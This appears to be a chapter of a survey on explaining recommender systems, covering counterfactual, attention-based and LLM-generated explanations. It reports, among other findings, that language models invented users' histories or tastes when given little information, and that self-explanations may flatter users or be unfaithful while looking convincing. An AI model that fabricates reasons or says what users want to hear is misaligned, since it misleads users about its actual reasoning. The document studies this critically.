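ACCENT also approximates the effect of removing several actions by adding up their separate effects. Tran and colleagues consider this acceptable because the sets are usually small. But Ana's set has only two films, and their separate effects add up to 0.20 while their joint effect is 0.60. In Tran and colleagues' own tests, the sum was sometimes too high, so the search stopped before it had removed enough actions. *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022) similarly warns that the search may return smaller sets with a higher risk of error. Tran and colleagues suggest retraining the recommender once the search stops and removing more actions if the item is still recommended.

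### Changing the history or retraining the network

Tran and colleagues retrained their recommenders to check the explanations for 452 users. The predicted replacement did replace the original recommendation in about 57% of cases for neural collaborative filtering, and in about 82% for a second network that also uses relations between films. So for the first recommender, more than four in ten of the "if you had not watched these" explanations were wrong about what would have happened.

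This is the retraining reading of a counterfactual, in which the question is whether the service would recommend X if A and B had never been in its training data. Nguyen and colleagues want to explain how the existing recommender behaves, so they use the fixed-model reading instead. They keep the parameters fixed and ask whether the same network would still recommend X to someone whose history lacked A and B. Ana's table shows the answer to this second question.

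Which reading makes sense depends on how the network represents a user. Standard neural collaborative filtering looks up a learned vector for each user's identifier. Its input doesn't include the user's history, so removing a film can have an effect only if the vector is retrained. An autoencoder takes the history as input at every request, so both readings apply. Removing A and B from Ana's row changes her scores immediately. Retraining without them would also remove their influence on what the network learned about which films go together, but two of the 575,128 entries in the film data can hardly have had much influence. For such a model the two readings should usually agree, except perhaps when X and Y are nearly tied.

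For PRINCE the difference mostly disappears, because the random walk computes its scores directly from the graph.

Two training runs on identical data can produce somewhat different networks, so an item may lose its place after retraining by chance. Tran and colleagues reduced this risk for their second network by turning off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training.

The two readings also make test results hard to compare. Nguyen and colleagues test ACCENT with fixed parameters in their benchmark and count a success only when the item leaves the top three or top five. ACCENT was designed to estimate the effect of missing training data and to find a set of data whose removal would move the item out of first place. The benchmark therefore counts a fall from first to second as a failure, even though it meets ACCENT's goal.

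### Removing links from a graph

A graph neural network scores a film for Ana partly from what other people watched, so a search can also remove links that are not hers. GREASE, a method for such networks by Chen, Silvestri and colleagues (2022), in *GREASE*, begins with the neighbourhood of the user and the item, which holds everything within two links of either. It trains a small graph network, the surrogate, to reproduce the vectors that the recommender has learned for the users and items in this neighbourhood. It then searches for links to remove by minimising

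s · max(0, s − m + 0.05) + (number of links removed) / 200

where s is the item's score and m is the lowest score on the top-K list. The first term falls to zero once the item is safely below the list, and the second keeps the set small. GREASE gives every link a value between 0 and 1, adjusts these values by gradient descent for up to 200 steps, and removes the links whose value is below 0.5. Of all the sets that push the item off the list, it keeps the one closest to the original graph.

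Chen and colleagues describe GREASE as a black-box method that needs only the recommender's predictions, but its surrogate learns from the recommender's internal vectors, which an outsider would not normally have. The search also tests for success on the surrogate, so a set may work there and fail on the real recommender. In the experiments, the recommenders passed information along three links and the surrogate along only two, so some mismatch is likely.

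GREASE can also search in reverse, starting without the user's and the item's links and restoring some until the item enters the list. Chen and colleagues call the result a factual explanation. It gives a sufficient reason for the recommendation, whereas a counterfactual explanation gives a necessary one. For Ana, film A is sufficient, because X scores 0.65 with only A in her history. "We recommend X because you watched A" is therefore defensible, but "without A we would not have recommended X" is false. Chen and colleagues' sample sentences for the two types of explanation mention the same item Y, which hides this difference.

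Other graph explainers come from tasks such as classifying the nodes of a network, where the aim is to find links whose removal changes the predicted class. Nguyen and colleagues adapted several of them by replacing "the class changes" with "the item leaves the list":

- CF-GNNExplainer learns a value for each link by gradient descent and expands its set of removed links from a small start.
- CF² normally looks for sufficient and necessary links together. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) describes GREASE as its extension to recommenders. Nguyen and colleagues use only the part that looks for necessary links, which starts with a large set and shrinks it.
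- UNR-Explainer uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many combinations of links and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. It rates a combination by the share of the top-K list that disappears with it.
- C2Explainer deals with a side effect of values between 0 and 1. A link at 0.4 is a fraction of a link, which the recommender never met in training, and its score may fall for that reason alone. C2Explainer rounds the values before it runs the network and ignores the rounding when it computes gradients. It can also add links.

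These searches can give answers that are correct but useless. For films in the top three on MovieLens 1M, CF² removed more than 62,000 links on average, about a tenth of all interactions in the data. UNR-Explainer removed about one but succeeded much less often. A list of 62,000 viewings, nearly all by strangers, explains nothing to the person who asked and could expose what those strangers watched. Ghazimatin and colleagues restricted PRINCE to the user's own actions partly to protect other people's privacy.

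### Histories that a real person might have

Even a short set of changes can leave a history as unlikely as those that random deletion produces. Černý, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*, call a counterfactual plausible if the altered history is likely given the histories in the training data. Their example is a viewer who gave *Pulp Fiction* four stars and wonders why the service recommends *Kill Bill*. She learns more if told that a three-star rating would have removed the recommendation than if told that a one-star rating would have, because she might easily have given three stars on another day, while one star would mean a different opinion of the film.

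Černý and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer optimisation problem. The solver looks for the altered history x′ that minimises the total change, Σ|xⱼ − x′ⱼ|, and can often prove that no smaller change works. A separate probability model, trained on real histories, estimates how likely x′ is. The method can require x′ to be at least as likely as the median history in the training data, or balance likelihood against the size of the change.

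The solver also needs a condition for when the item counts as removed. The simplest is that its score falls below a threshold, such as the score of the last item on the list. With this condition, about 30% of the counterfactuals left the item in the top-K list because the altered history had lowered the other scores too. A stricter condition requires enough other items to score at least as high as this item.

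Plausible explanations tend to change more entries in the user's history. On Yelp reviews reduced to yes-or-no records, the strict version changed an average of 1.65 entries without the probability model, 2.71 when it balanced likelihood against size, and 4.16 with the median requirement. These figures are for EASE, a linear recommender whose scores are weighted sums of the history. Solvers can handle neural networks in principle, but Černý and colleagues did not test one.

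They also asked 20 people to rate explanations of shop recommendations based on their own card payments. The version that used the score threshold without the probability model was rated highest, significantly above the two versions that combined the threshold with such a model. It also produced the shortest explanations, which the respondents said they preferred. Plausibility did not raise the ratings in this small sample, and evidently neither did accuracy, since the best-rated version does not guarantee that the shop would lose its place.

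Diffusion, the noise-removal technique that some recommenders use, can also generate realistic histories. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) cites a paper on this, *Minimal-Perturbation Counterfactuals through Guided Denoising Diffusion for Recommender Systems Explanation* (Mohammadi, Peintner, Müller and Zangerle, SIGIR, July 2026). In guided diffusion generally, a network trained to remove noise keeps the result close to real data, while a second signal steers each step towards a chosen outcome. For a counterfactual, that outcome would be a list without the item. A solver can sometimes prove that a change is the smallest possible, but noise removal alone does not guarantee this.

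### Why this item and not that one?

PRINCE and ACCENT identify the item that would replace the recommended one, so their explanations already compare two items. *Comparative Explanations via Counterfactual Reasoning in Recommendations* (Yu, 2025) focuses on this comparison and changes the items instead of the user's history.

In Yu's example, a recommender scores a headphone by multiplying how much a shopper cares about each aspect by how good the headphone is on that aspect, then adding the results. Headphone A gets 4 × 4.5 for battery, 5 × 3 for comfort and 3 × 3 for price, or 42 in total, and headphone B gets 40. The smallest reduction that puts A behind B is in comfort, where a cut from 3 to 2.5 lowers A's total to 39.5. An ordinary counterfactual method would therefore give comfort as the reason for recommending A, even though B is more comfortable.

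Yu calls this a factual error. The explanation correctly describes the score, since A would lose its lead if its comfort were slightly lower, but it is a bad answer for someone choosing between A and B. Yu's method, CoCountER, swaps the two headphones' values on as few aspects as possible until their order reverses. For A and B, only swapping the prices reverses the order. Comfort is the deciding aspect between A and a third headphone, C.

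The reason given therefore depends on which rival is chosen. Yu notes that a rival further down the ranking allows more aspects to qualify, so a service could make a recommendation look better justified by comparing it with a weak alternative. CoCountER also needs a recommender that takes aspect scores as input, which Yu derives from how often and how favourably Amazon reviews mention each aspect. A network that receives only viewing records has no aspect scores to swap.

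### Can anyone act on the answer?

A common argument for counterfactual explanations is that people can act on them. Ghazimatin and colleagues say that an explanation should often show users how to get more relevant recommendations, and that users control only their own actions. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) likewise claims to give "actionable feedback" through sentences that attribute a recommendation of *John Wick* to two films the viewer liked.

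But Ana cannot unwatch A and B; she can only delete the record, if her service allows it. If the recommender is an autoencoder that reads the stored history, X would then disappear from her list at the next request. If it looks up a learned vector instead, her list would not change until the service updated that vector, and the retraining tests of ACCENT show that even then the predicted replacement often fails to appear. She has no control over a link that belongs to another viewer.

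Deleting the record might not help her even if it worked. A and B may also support recommendations she likes, and she could lose those too. In return she gets Y, which the recommender had ranked lower for her. In one PRINCE explanation, the recommender suggests a baby stroller because of a high rating for a nursery storage unit, and would otherwise have suggested a device for streaming television. A parent looking for a stroller has no reason to act on that explanation, though it may describe the recommender correctly.

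The evidence for actionability is a survey of 500 online workers by Ghazimatin and colleagues. The workers chose between explanations based on the user's own actions and explanations that follow a path through other users and items. The first kind was more useful to 70% of them and mattered more to 61%, but the researchers had described it to them as allowing users to control their recommendations. In a separate test, workers who imagined being the customer rated PRINCE's explanations 1.91 out of 3 for usefulness and the path explanations 1.78, where 2 meant "partially useful". Nobody in either study deleted an action and looked at the new list, so the results show that people like the idea of control but provide little evidence about whether they would gain any.

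Ana may learn more by choosing the change herself. She hated film A, and if she ran the network without it, she would see that X is still recommended. The search for a smallest set would never show her this, because it keeps only changes that remove X.

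## Can a recommender be built to explain itself?

The methods described so far probe a finished recommender. Engineers can also design the network so that some of the numbers it computes on the way to a score have a meaning, and then show those numbers to the user. Such an explanation takes almost no extra computation, because the network computes the numbers anyway. But only part of the computation becomes readable, and the rest can change what the readable part means.

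### Attention weights

Attention is a component of a network that sets how much each input counts. For each film in Ana's history, the network computes a relevance r and turns these values into weights with the softmax function:

αᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σ exp(rⱼ)

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The network multiplies each film's vector by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum to later layers.

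Suppose Ana has watched films A, B and D, each film's vector is a single number, and the weighted sum is X's score.

| Film | Weight | Vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.20 |

X scores 0.34. D lowers that score. Without D, the weights of A and B would rise to 0.50 each and X would score 0.90. But a service that explains its recommendations with attention weights would show Ana the second column, where D looks like the main reason for recommending X.

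The attention weights don't show the vectors they are applied to or what the later layers do. Stacking several attention layers makes the weights even harder to interpret. After the first layer, the vector in film A's position already contains information from films B and D, so a second-layer weight on that position no longer reflects film A alone.

### Paths through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links, such as the link between a film and its director. If Ana watched film A and the same person directed films A and X, the graph contains the path Ana → A → director → X. Some recommenders follow links from the user, choosing one at each step, and recommend the item they reach. Others collect many paths to a candidate item, turn each path into a vector and combine the vectors into a score.

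Anyone can read the path and check its facts, but they can't see why the network selected it over the many other paths that usually connect a user with an item.

Models that combine paths often use attention weights to choose which path to show as the explanation. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is Not the Only Choice*, trained such a model three times and got different weights for the same 16 paths each time. They also object that attention favours common paths. In Amazon's data on musical instruments, the category "Musical Instrument" has more links than any other, so many paths run through it. An explanation based on one of these paths, such as "You bought a musical instrument, and this is one too", would apply to almost everything in that part of the shop.

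Even if both objections hold, the weights may describe the network accurately. Three training runs produce three networks, which may use the paths differently, and a network may rely on an uninformative path. The objections matter more to a user who wants a stable and specific reason.

Li and colleagues replace the attention weights with a measure of how easily a path can lower the score. For each path, they look for a change γ to its vector that minimises

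‖γ‖₂² + a‖γ‖₁ + λ · max(0, b − (s − s′))

where s is the item's score before the change and s′ the score after it. The first two terms keep the change small, and the last pushes the score down by at least b. The resulting fall in the score becomes the path's importance. In other words, they add a post-hoc method to a recommender that already came with its own explanations.

### Named features

A feature-level model computes its prediction from named aspects of an item. Yu's headphone recommender, which weights battery, comfort and price for each shopper, is the simplest kind. *From Intrinsic to Counterfactual* (2021) describes a model that sets such weights with attention. Attention usually multiplies learned vectors, but in this model it multiplies the features themselves, so a reader can see how much weight each feature carried. The model still learns the weights from vectors for identifiers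 and features, so the reader can't see why price, say, matters so much for one shopper.

A model like this can use only the information its listed features cover. A designer can add an unnamed vector to capture everything else, which may improve accuracy, but then part of the score doesn't come from any named feature.

### Where the readable part of MG-GAT ends

*Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention* (Leng, Liu and Ruiz, 2026) combines attention over neighbours with named features. Its network, MG-GAT, predicts star ratings on the review site Yelp. It uses one graph of friendships between users and another that links each business to up to 40 others. The linked businesses are near each other, share customers, share categories, or are ones that a language model places close together in customers' perception.

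For a business i and its neighbour k, with attribute lists Sᵢ and Sₖ, MG-GAT computes

e(k→i) = p · Sᵢ + q · Sₖ

The lists p and q hold a coefficient for every attribute. Leng and colleagues call these coefficients feature relevance. MG-GAT shrinks any negative e towards zero, then applies a softmax over all of i's neighbours. The resulting weights form the neighbour importance graph. The user side works the same way, with friends as neighbours.

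Suppose q gives chicken wings 0.8, takeout 0.2 and a full bar −0.6. Neighbour P offers wings and takeout, so its attributes add up to 1.0. Neighbour Q offers wings and a full bar, so its sum is 0.2. The restaurant's own attributes add the same amount to both sums, so they can be left out. The softmax gives P a weight of 0.69 and Q 0.31.

MG-GAT uses these weights to average the neighbours' transformed attributes, and a reader can follow every step up to this point. The average then passes through two nonlinear layers, the first of which also takes in the restaurant's own attributes. Next, MG-GAT adds a vector that it learned from the ratings and that corresponds to no attribute. It builds the user's vector in the same way, multiplies it by the restaurant's vector and adjusts for users and businesses whose ratings run high or low. A reader cannot follow any of the steps after the averaging.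 Some of the attributes also have no name, because Leng and colleagues extract them mathematically from the record of who rated what.

The weights are also less personal than they appear in the explanations. In the formulas, a restaurant's neighbour weights do not depend on the user, so they are the same for everyone who receives the recommendation. Leng and colleagues make the explanation personal by mentioning only neighbours that the user has rated highly. One of their explanations recommends Fanzone Wings & Ribs to people who loved the wings at Church's Chicken. But if Church's Chicken is a neighbour of Fanzone, it contributes to Fanzone's vector even for people who have never eaten at Church's Chicken. The user's rating of Church's Chicken affects the prediction through her vector, most of which is unreadable.

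### What the readable version costs

Leng and colleagues trained MG-GAT on ratings in Ontario and Pennsylvania from 2009 to 2016, tuned it on ratings from 2017 and tested it on ratings from 2018. They compared it with fourteen other models. The table gives the root-mean-square error, in stars, for some of them. This measure counts large errors more heavily.

| Model | What a reader can see | Ontario | Pennsylvania |
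|---|---|---|---|
| MG-GAT, nonlinear | Neighbour weights | 1.130 | 1.217 |
| DGAN | Weights on hidden vectors | 1.203 | 1.250 |
| MG-GAT, readable | Neighbour weights and attributes | 1.210 | 1.249 |
| IGMC | Nothing | 1.268 | 1.305 |
| SVD++ | Nothing | 1.284 | 1.339 |
| KGAT | Weights in a knowledge graph | 1.383 | 1.450 |
| IFM | Item features | 1.410 | 1.490 |

The nonlinear version still shows neighbour weights but cannot trace them to attributes. The readable version, which does trace them, is less accurate by 0.080 stars in Ontario and 0.032 in Pennsylvania. Leng and colleagues call the difference minor, but in Ontario it is larger than the readable version's 0.074-star advantage over SVD++, a method from 2008.

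Much of that lead comes from extra data. Without the graphs and attributes, MG-GAT's error in Ontario was 1.325, worse than that of SVD++, which uses neither. KGAT and IFM had attributes but no friendship or business graphs, so their poor results are weak evidence against knowledge graphs or named features in general.

These are also errors in predicted ratings, which do not directly measure the quality of a top-K list. Leng and colleagues left out top-K measures because most users had given too few ratings. In Ontario, 63% of users had rated only one business.

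### Is attention an explanation?

In 2017, attention still looked like a solution to the opacity of deep recommenders. That year, the survey *Deep Learning based Recommender System* argued that attention weights give insight into a network's inner workings and provide explainable results for users.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this view on language tasks. They found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they looked for such weights by shuffling the original ones, or by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals that barely changed the output.

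In Ana's example, moving all of B's weight to A gives A a weight of 0.60 and B a weight of zero, but X still scores 0.34. The same score can therefore be attributed to both films or to A alone, depending on which set of weights is used.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. In the example, the two films are interchangeable because their vectors are equal, but the weights alone cannot show whether moving weight from one to the other changes the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests: replace the learned weights with equal ones, measure how much the weights vary between training runs, give the learned weights to a simpler network, and train a whole network to reach the same predictions with different weights.

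*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) summarises the results. On some datasets equal weights did about as well as learned ones, so attention could explain little there. The simpler network did significantly better with the learned weights than without them, which suggests that the weights carry information about the words. Training a network to use different weights was difficult, and success depended on the task. The survey also reports Serrano and Smith's (2019) finding that highly weighted words usually influenced the output more than the least weighted ones, but that many words often had to be removed before the decision changed.

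Together these results support the claim that attention weights can hold information about what influences a network's predictions, but not that they reliably rank the reasons for a single prediction. MG-GAT raises a similar doubt. Its error in Ontario was 1.244 when only the ten least predictive attributes set the neighbour weights, compared with 1.230 for the ten most predictive. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence of which attributes explain a prediction.

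The dispute began with text, but Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026) tested recommenders in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*. They took explanations from one network and tested them on a second network with the same design, trained on histories with random gaps. They sorted the actions in each history by importance, blanked out 5% at a time, recorded the second network's predicted probability and correlated it with importance. A correlation of −1 is ideal, because blanking the most important actions should lower the probability most.

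When the task was to predict whether someone would watch a short video for at least 18 seconds, raw attention in a standard transformer scored +0.930. Blanking the videos with the highest weights left the predicted probability higher than blanking those with the lowest, possibly because the network gave high weights to videos that counted against watching. But the results depended heavily on the recommender. With BERT4Rec, a sequence model that learns by filling in hidden items, raw attention scored −0.746 on the videos and −0.944 on films.

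Combining attention with gradients gave scores below −0.9 for BERT4Rec and for SASRec, the sequence model by Kang and McAuley. In the standard transformer, it scored only −0.308 on histories of 1,000 videos, where attention spreads almost evenly over the history. All these scores use probabilities averaged over the test histories, so individual explanations can still be wrong even when the score is close to −1.

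Even accurate attention weights may not help the people who see them. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) ran experiments with people, considering only tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance. They still concluded that attention was unsuitable as an explanation when the goal is to increase people's trust and reliance.

### Showing what counted against an item

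Softmax weights are never negative, so a network needs another way to represent evidence against an item. RecPIE, the recommender in *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025), receives one text for each item and another against it. It gives more attention to the text against when people rated the item poorly. The two texts get about 39% of the attention, and the rest goes to learned vectors for the consumer, the place and the history, which a reader cannot interpret.

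*Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (Schellingerhout, 2024) describes OKRA, the successor to a graph network for job matching that had been tested in a user study. OKRA can separate the evidence for a match from the evidence against it. It also predicted matches better than other leading models, but Schellingerhout had not yet evaluated its explanations.

MG-GAT's coefficients have signs, but Leng and colleagues drop them when choosing which attributes to mention, because they rank attributes by absolute size. In the example with P and Q, the full bar gets 0.31 × 0.6 = 0.19 and takeout gets 0.69 × 0.2 = 0.14. An explanation limited to two attributes would therefore mention wings and the full bar, although the full bar lowered Q's weight. Keeping the signs would solve only part of the problem, because a positive coefficient means that a neighbour counts for more, and that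 neighbour may still lower the predicted rating in the later layers.

### Built-in or post-hoc?

A post-hoc method costs no accuracy. With one, a service in Ontario could use the nonlinear MG-GAT and keep its error of 1.130.

The comparison is less clear for fidelity. MG-GAT's neighbour weights are exactly the ones the network used, whereas LIME or sampled SHAP values are estimates. But the weights describe only one step of the network's computation, while a LIME or SHAP attribution covers everything from the input to the score. Leng and colleagues' comparison of MG-GAT's explanations with SHAP's cannot show which method better matches the recommender, because it relied only on people's ratings of the texts and took the SHAP values from a separate model trained on attributes alone.

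The test by Pandey and colleagues is more informative. TimeSliver, a network designed to produce its own importance scores, stayed below −0.8 on every dataset, with as little as a fifth of the parameters of the other networks. Integrated gradients, a post-hoc method, stayed below −0.9. A built-in explanation can therefore come close to the best post-hoc ones, but not all do, since raw attention is also part of the network and scored poorly.

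Built-in explanations also restrict later changes to the recommender. MG-GAT can trace weights to attributes only if its first layer is linear, so an engineer who adds a nonlinear layer there loses that part of the explanation. SHAP still works after a redesign because it needs only the recommender's scores. Leng and colleagues think their approach could work for other recommenders that expose a short list of influential neighbours or past items and can link them to known attributes, but they have not tested this.

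The two approaches can also work together. *CLEAR* (Nisimov, 2022) uses the attention in BERT4Rec to build a graph of likely causes and picks a set of past items from it. The method then deletes those items from the history and reruns the recommender to check that the recommendation changes. Its explanations were shorter than those based directly on attention weights, and its replacement recommendations ranked higher in the original top-K list.

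## Can a language model state the reasons without inventing them?

Suppose films C and X are thrillers, while A and B are comedies. A language model might write to Ana, "You enjoyed the slow-burning suspense of C, so you will love X." Ana did watch C, but deleting it from her record lowers X's score only from 0.80 to 0.75, and X stays at the top of her list. Deleting A and B, which the explanation doesn't mention, lowers the score to 0.20 and takes X off the list. The word "enjoyed" is also a guess, since her record shows only that she watched C.

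Researchers who study generated text usually call fidelity "faithfulness". According to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), explanations from language models are more plausible than those from other methods but are not guaranteed to be faithful.

What Ana can learn from such a sentence depends on how the language model produced it. The model may have been given only her history and a description of X, or the result of an attribution or counterfactual method to put into words. Or it may be the recommender itself, explaining its own choice.

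### Learning from reviews

Before prompting became common, text generators learned to explain recommendations by imitating customer reviews. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, trace these generators from recurrent networks (Att2Seq and NRT) through transformers (PETER and CER) to PEPLER, which fine-tunes the language model GPT-2. Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025), in *FIRE*, object that a review records a buyer's experience, whereas an explanation should name the interactions and features behind the recommendation. In one of their examples, PEPLER's entire explanation is "this is a great movie".

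### Writing a reason without seeing the recommender

A language model given only Ana's history and the plot of X can still produce a reason for her to watch it. Its text may be good evidence that she has a reason to watch X, but it is not evidence of why X scored highly. If the service switched to a network that recommended X for different reasons, the language model would receive the same prompt and could write the same text.

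Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, tested how a language model explains recommendations when it lacks information. Their recommender follows paths through a knowledge graph of films. The language model, gpt-oss 120b, explained 989 recommendations under 18 prompts. Some prompts contained the path that led to the film, some contained up to 20 films from the user's history, and some contained neither. With no information about the user's tastes, the model made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. Two other language models did the same.

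The researchers then asked 216 people and 14 language models to rate explanations on six statements, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation", from 1 to 5. The table gives the average rating across all six statements for the five prompts that people rated.

| What the prompt added to the film's title | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reader is a layperson; aim is transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
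| Reader is a layperson; history; aim is transparency | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Reader is a layperson; history | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| History | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The recommender's path | 3.12 | 2.61 |

Only the prompt in the last row told the language model how the recommender had come to recommend the film, and both groups rated the resulting explanations lowest. People gave the highest ratings to explanations whose personal details the language model must have invented.

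Length may account for part of the difference. The path-based explanations averaged one sentence of about 28 words, and both groups tended to rate longer texts higher. The participants were also judging recommendations made for someone else, so they had little chance of noticing an invented history. Ana would notice if a sentence mentioned a film she had never seen, but she could not tell whether a film she had seen influenced the score.

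Generated explanations can also change when the user's history changes only slightly. Zhang and Friedman (2026), in *RobustExplain*, added noise such as accidental clicks to users' histories and found that the explanations of four language models were only moderately stable. The larger models were up to 8% more stable. But a stable explanation is not necessarily faithful, because if an extra click changes why the recommender chose X, the explanation should change too.

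### Putting a computed result into words

A language model can instead receive Ana's Shapley values, 0.317 each for A and B and 0.067 for C, and write, "We recommend X mainly because you watched A and B." This sentence is evidence about the recommender if the values are accurate and the wording preserves them. The wording must not suggest, for example, that deleting A alone would take X off her list.

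Language models can apparently keep to the material they receive. Wardatzky and colleagues checked ten explanations for each prompt and found that the explanations used the path when the prompt included it. When the prompt also contained the user's history, the language model still mentioned only the film on the path.

In *RecExplainer*, Lei, Lian and colleagues (2023) train a language model to reproduce the recommender's behaviour and then ask it for explanations, which they report have high fidelity. But agreement on the recommendations alone would not establish that the reasons agree, since an imitator could recommend X to Ana because of C and still match the original recommender's list exactly.

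### From a list of removed films to a sentence

Counterfactual explanations often contain too many films to fit in a sentence. In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, a paper for a conference in November 2026, Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues look for sets of films whose removal pushes an autoencoder's top recommendation out of the top five. On MovieLens 1M, the sets averaged about 10 films with ACCENT, 12 with SPINRec and 21 with SHAP. The researchers treated sets of more than 50 films as failures and left out sets of one or two, which need no summary.

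The method gives a language model up to 20 of the removed films and up to 20 films from the rest of the user's history. The prompt describes the films only by release year and genre, so the model cannot use outside information about particular titles. The model then writes a short summary, such as "comedy and drama films from 1990s", to follow the words "Because you watched".

Two scores measure how well a text T summarises the removed films. Let m(T, i) be 1 if the text fits film i and 0 if it does not (some judges also give values in between). With C for the sampled removed films and R for the sampled remaining ones,

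correctness = (1/|C|) · Σ m(T, i), summed over the films i in C

informativeness = correctness − (1/|R|) · Σ m(T, j), summed over the films j in R

If "comedies from the 1990s" fits 6 of 12 removed films and 5 of 20 remaining ones, its correctness is 0.50 and its informativeness is 0.25. A text that fits every film Ana has watched has a correctness of 1 but an informativeness of 0.

Cahlik and colleagues also fine-tuned the language models to prefer the better of two candidate texts, as scored by a prompted language model. Because the models had been trained on those scores, the final test instead used small classifiers trained on human judgements. On 100 test cases for each task, the classifiers matched human judgements 92% of the time on whether a text fitted a film and 91% on whether it was well written. The table shows some of the results before and after fine-tuning.

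| Method and language model | Correctness | Informativeness | Linguistic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCENT, Gemma 3 12B | 0.43 → 0.49 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 0.72 → 0.72 |
| SPINRec, Qwen3 8B | 0.39 → 0.50 | 0.15 → 0.22 | 0.75 → 0.64 |
| LIME-RS, Ministral 8B | 0.32 → 0.52 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.86 → 0.59 |
| SHAP, Gemma 3 12B | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.71 → 0.76 |

SPINRec with Qwen3 had the highest informativeness in the experiment, at 0.22. On average, its texts fitted half of the removed films and 28% of the remaining ones. Fine-tuning raised correctness most for LIME-RS with Ministral, but largely by making the texts more general, since after it they also fitted 39% of the remaining films.

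One published example, "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s", has the same fault as the sentence that credits film C. It received full marks for linguistic quality but scored −0.20 for informativeness, meaning it fitted the films that stayed in the history better than the films whose removal changed the list.

Cahlik and colleagues conclude that the summaries stay grounded in the counterfactuals. The scores support a weaker claim, because they come from comparing the text with lists of films, not from testing it on the recommender. The autoencoder received only viewing records, so it had no information about genres or decades. "Comedies from the 1990s" is a label that the language model added afterwards to a group of films. A direct test would be to delete every film that fits the label and check whether the recommendation disappears.

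### When the language model is the recommender

Some language models both choose the item and explain the choice. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes recommenders that show the user their intermediate reasoning. Reasoning written before the recommendation can influence it, because the model generates each word from the words before it, but an explanation written afterwards cannot. Either kind of text may leave out some of what affected the choice.

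*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that a language model can accurately explain its own predictions. The model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without access to information about how it made that prediction. It may also hallucinate or tell users what they want to hear. Asking for an explanation can make the prediction worse, so a recommendation given with reasons may differ from the one the model would have made without them.

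One way to test such explanations is to ask the model for a counterfactual and check whether it changes the model's answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) did this with ten language models, ranging from about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, for example as a positive or negative film review. It then edited the text as little as possible to try to change its own answer, and classified the edited version. The share of answers that changed, which is the measure of faithfulness, rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

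In one version of the test, the model first had to name the evidence for its answer and then edit that evidence. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with passages people had marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often. The explanations therefore looked better to a human reader but were less faithful.

Kalyvas and colleagues used tasks with two possible answers, not rankings of thousands of films, but the same kind of test would work for Ana. If a language model recommends X and names C as the film that made the difference, someone can delete C and ask again. If the model no longer recommends X, this would show that it can predict its own behaviour in this case, but not that its explanation describes how it chose X.

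### Feeding the reasons back into the recommender

Text can also become part of the recommender's input. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) uses written guidelines to steer the recommendation and shows users what guided it. LR-Recsys, the forerunner of RecPIE, does something similar for individual items. In *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, Wang, Li and Chen describe how it works:

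1. The language model Llama 3.1 receives the last few items a consumer chose and a profile of a candidate item.
2. It writes one sentence on why she chose the candidate and one on why she did not, whatever she actually did.
3. A small autoencoder compresses each sentence into eight numbers.
4. A neural network combines these numbers with learned vectors for the consumer, the item, the history and the context, and predicts her rating.

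LR-Recsys did better than all 14 rival recommenders on three datasets. Its root-mean-square error was lower than the best rival's by 5% for TripAdvisor hotels, 11% for Yelp restaurants and 20% for Amazon films. Trained on a quarter of the data, it did about as well as PETER, one of the strongest rivals, trained on all of it. The table shows how the error on Amazon films depends on the text. The ratings were presumably rescaled, since an error of 0.17 stars would be implausibly small.

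| Source of the prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| LR-Recsys, reasons for and against | 0.167 |
| LR-Recsys, reasons for only | 0.170 |
| LR-Recsys, reasons for and against from GPT-2 | 0.180 |
| LR-Recsys, summary of the history instead of reasons | 0.208 |
| PETER | 0.210 |
| LR-Recsys, one explanation based on the language model's guess | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 0.268 |

Wang, Li and Chen think the gains come from the language model's ability to pick out the few features that matter. They consider a linear model with n examples and p features, of which only s are relevant. If the relevant features have to be learned from the data, the error shrinks in proportion to √(s · log p / n). If those features are given in advance, the error shrinks in proportion to √(s / n), which is about a third as large when p is 10,000. Wang, Li and Chen argue that a language model can better identify the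 features that matter everywhere because its training text describes purchases in many different settings. In their experiments, language models that were better at reasoning generally produced larger gains, and a summary of the history produced hardly any.

The evidence for this account is mixed. GPT-2, an old and weak language model, still achieved about 70% of the improvement over PETER on the film data. The summary prompt asked only about the consumer's tastes and left out the candidate film, so it may have performed poorly because nothing linked the tastes to the film rather than because it lacked reasoning.

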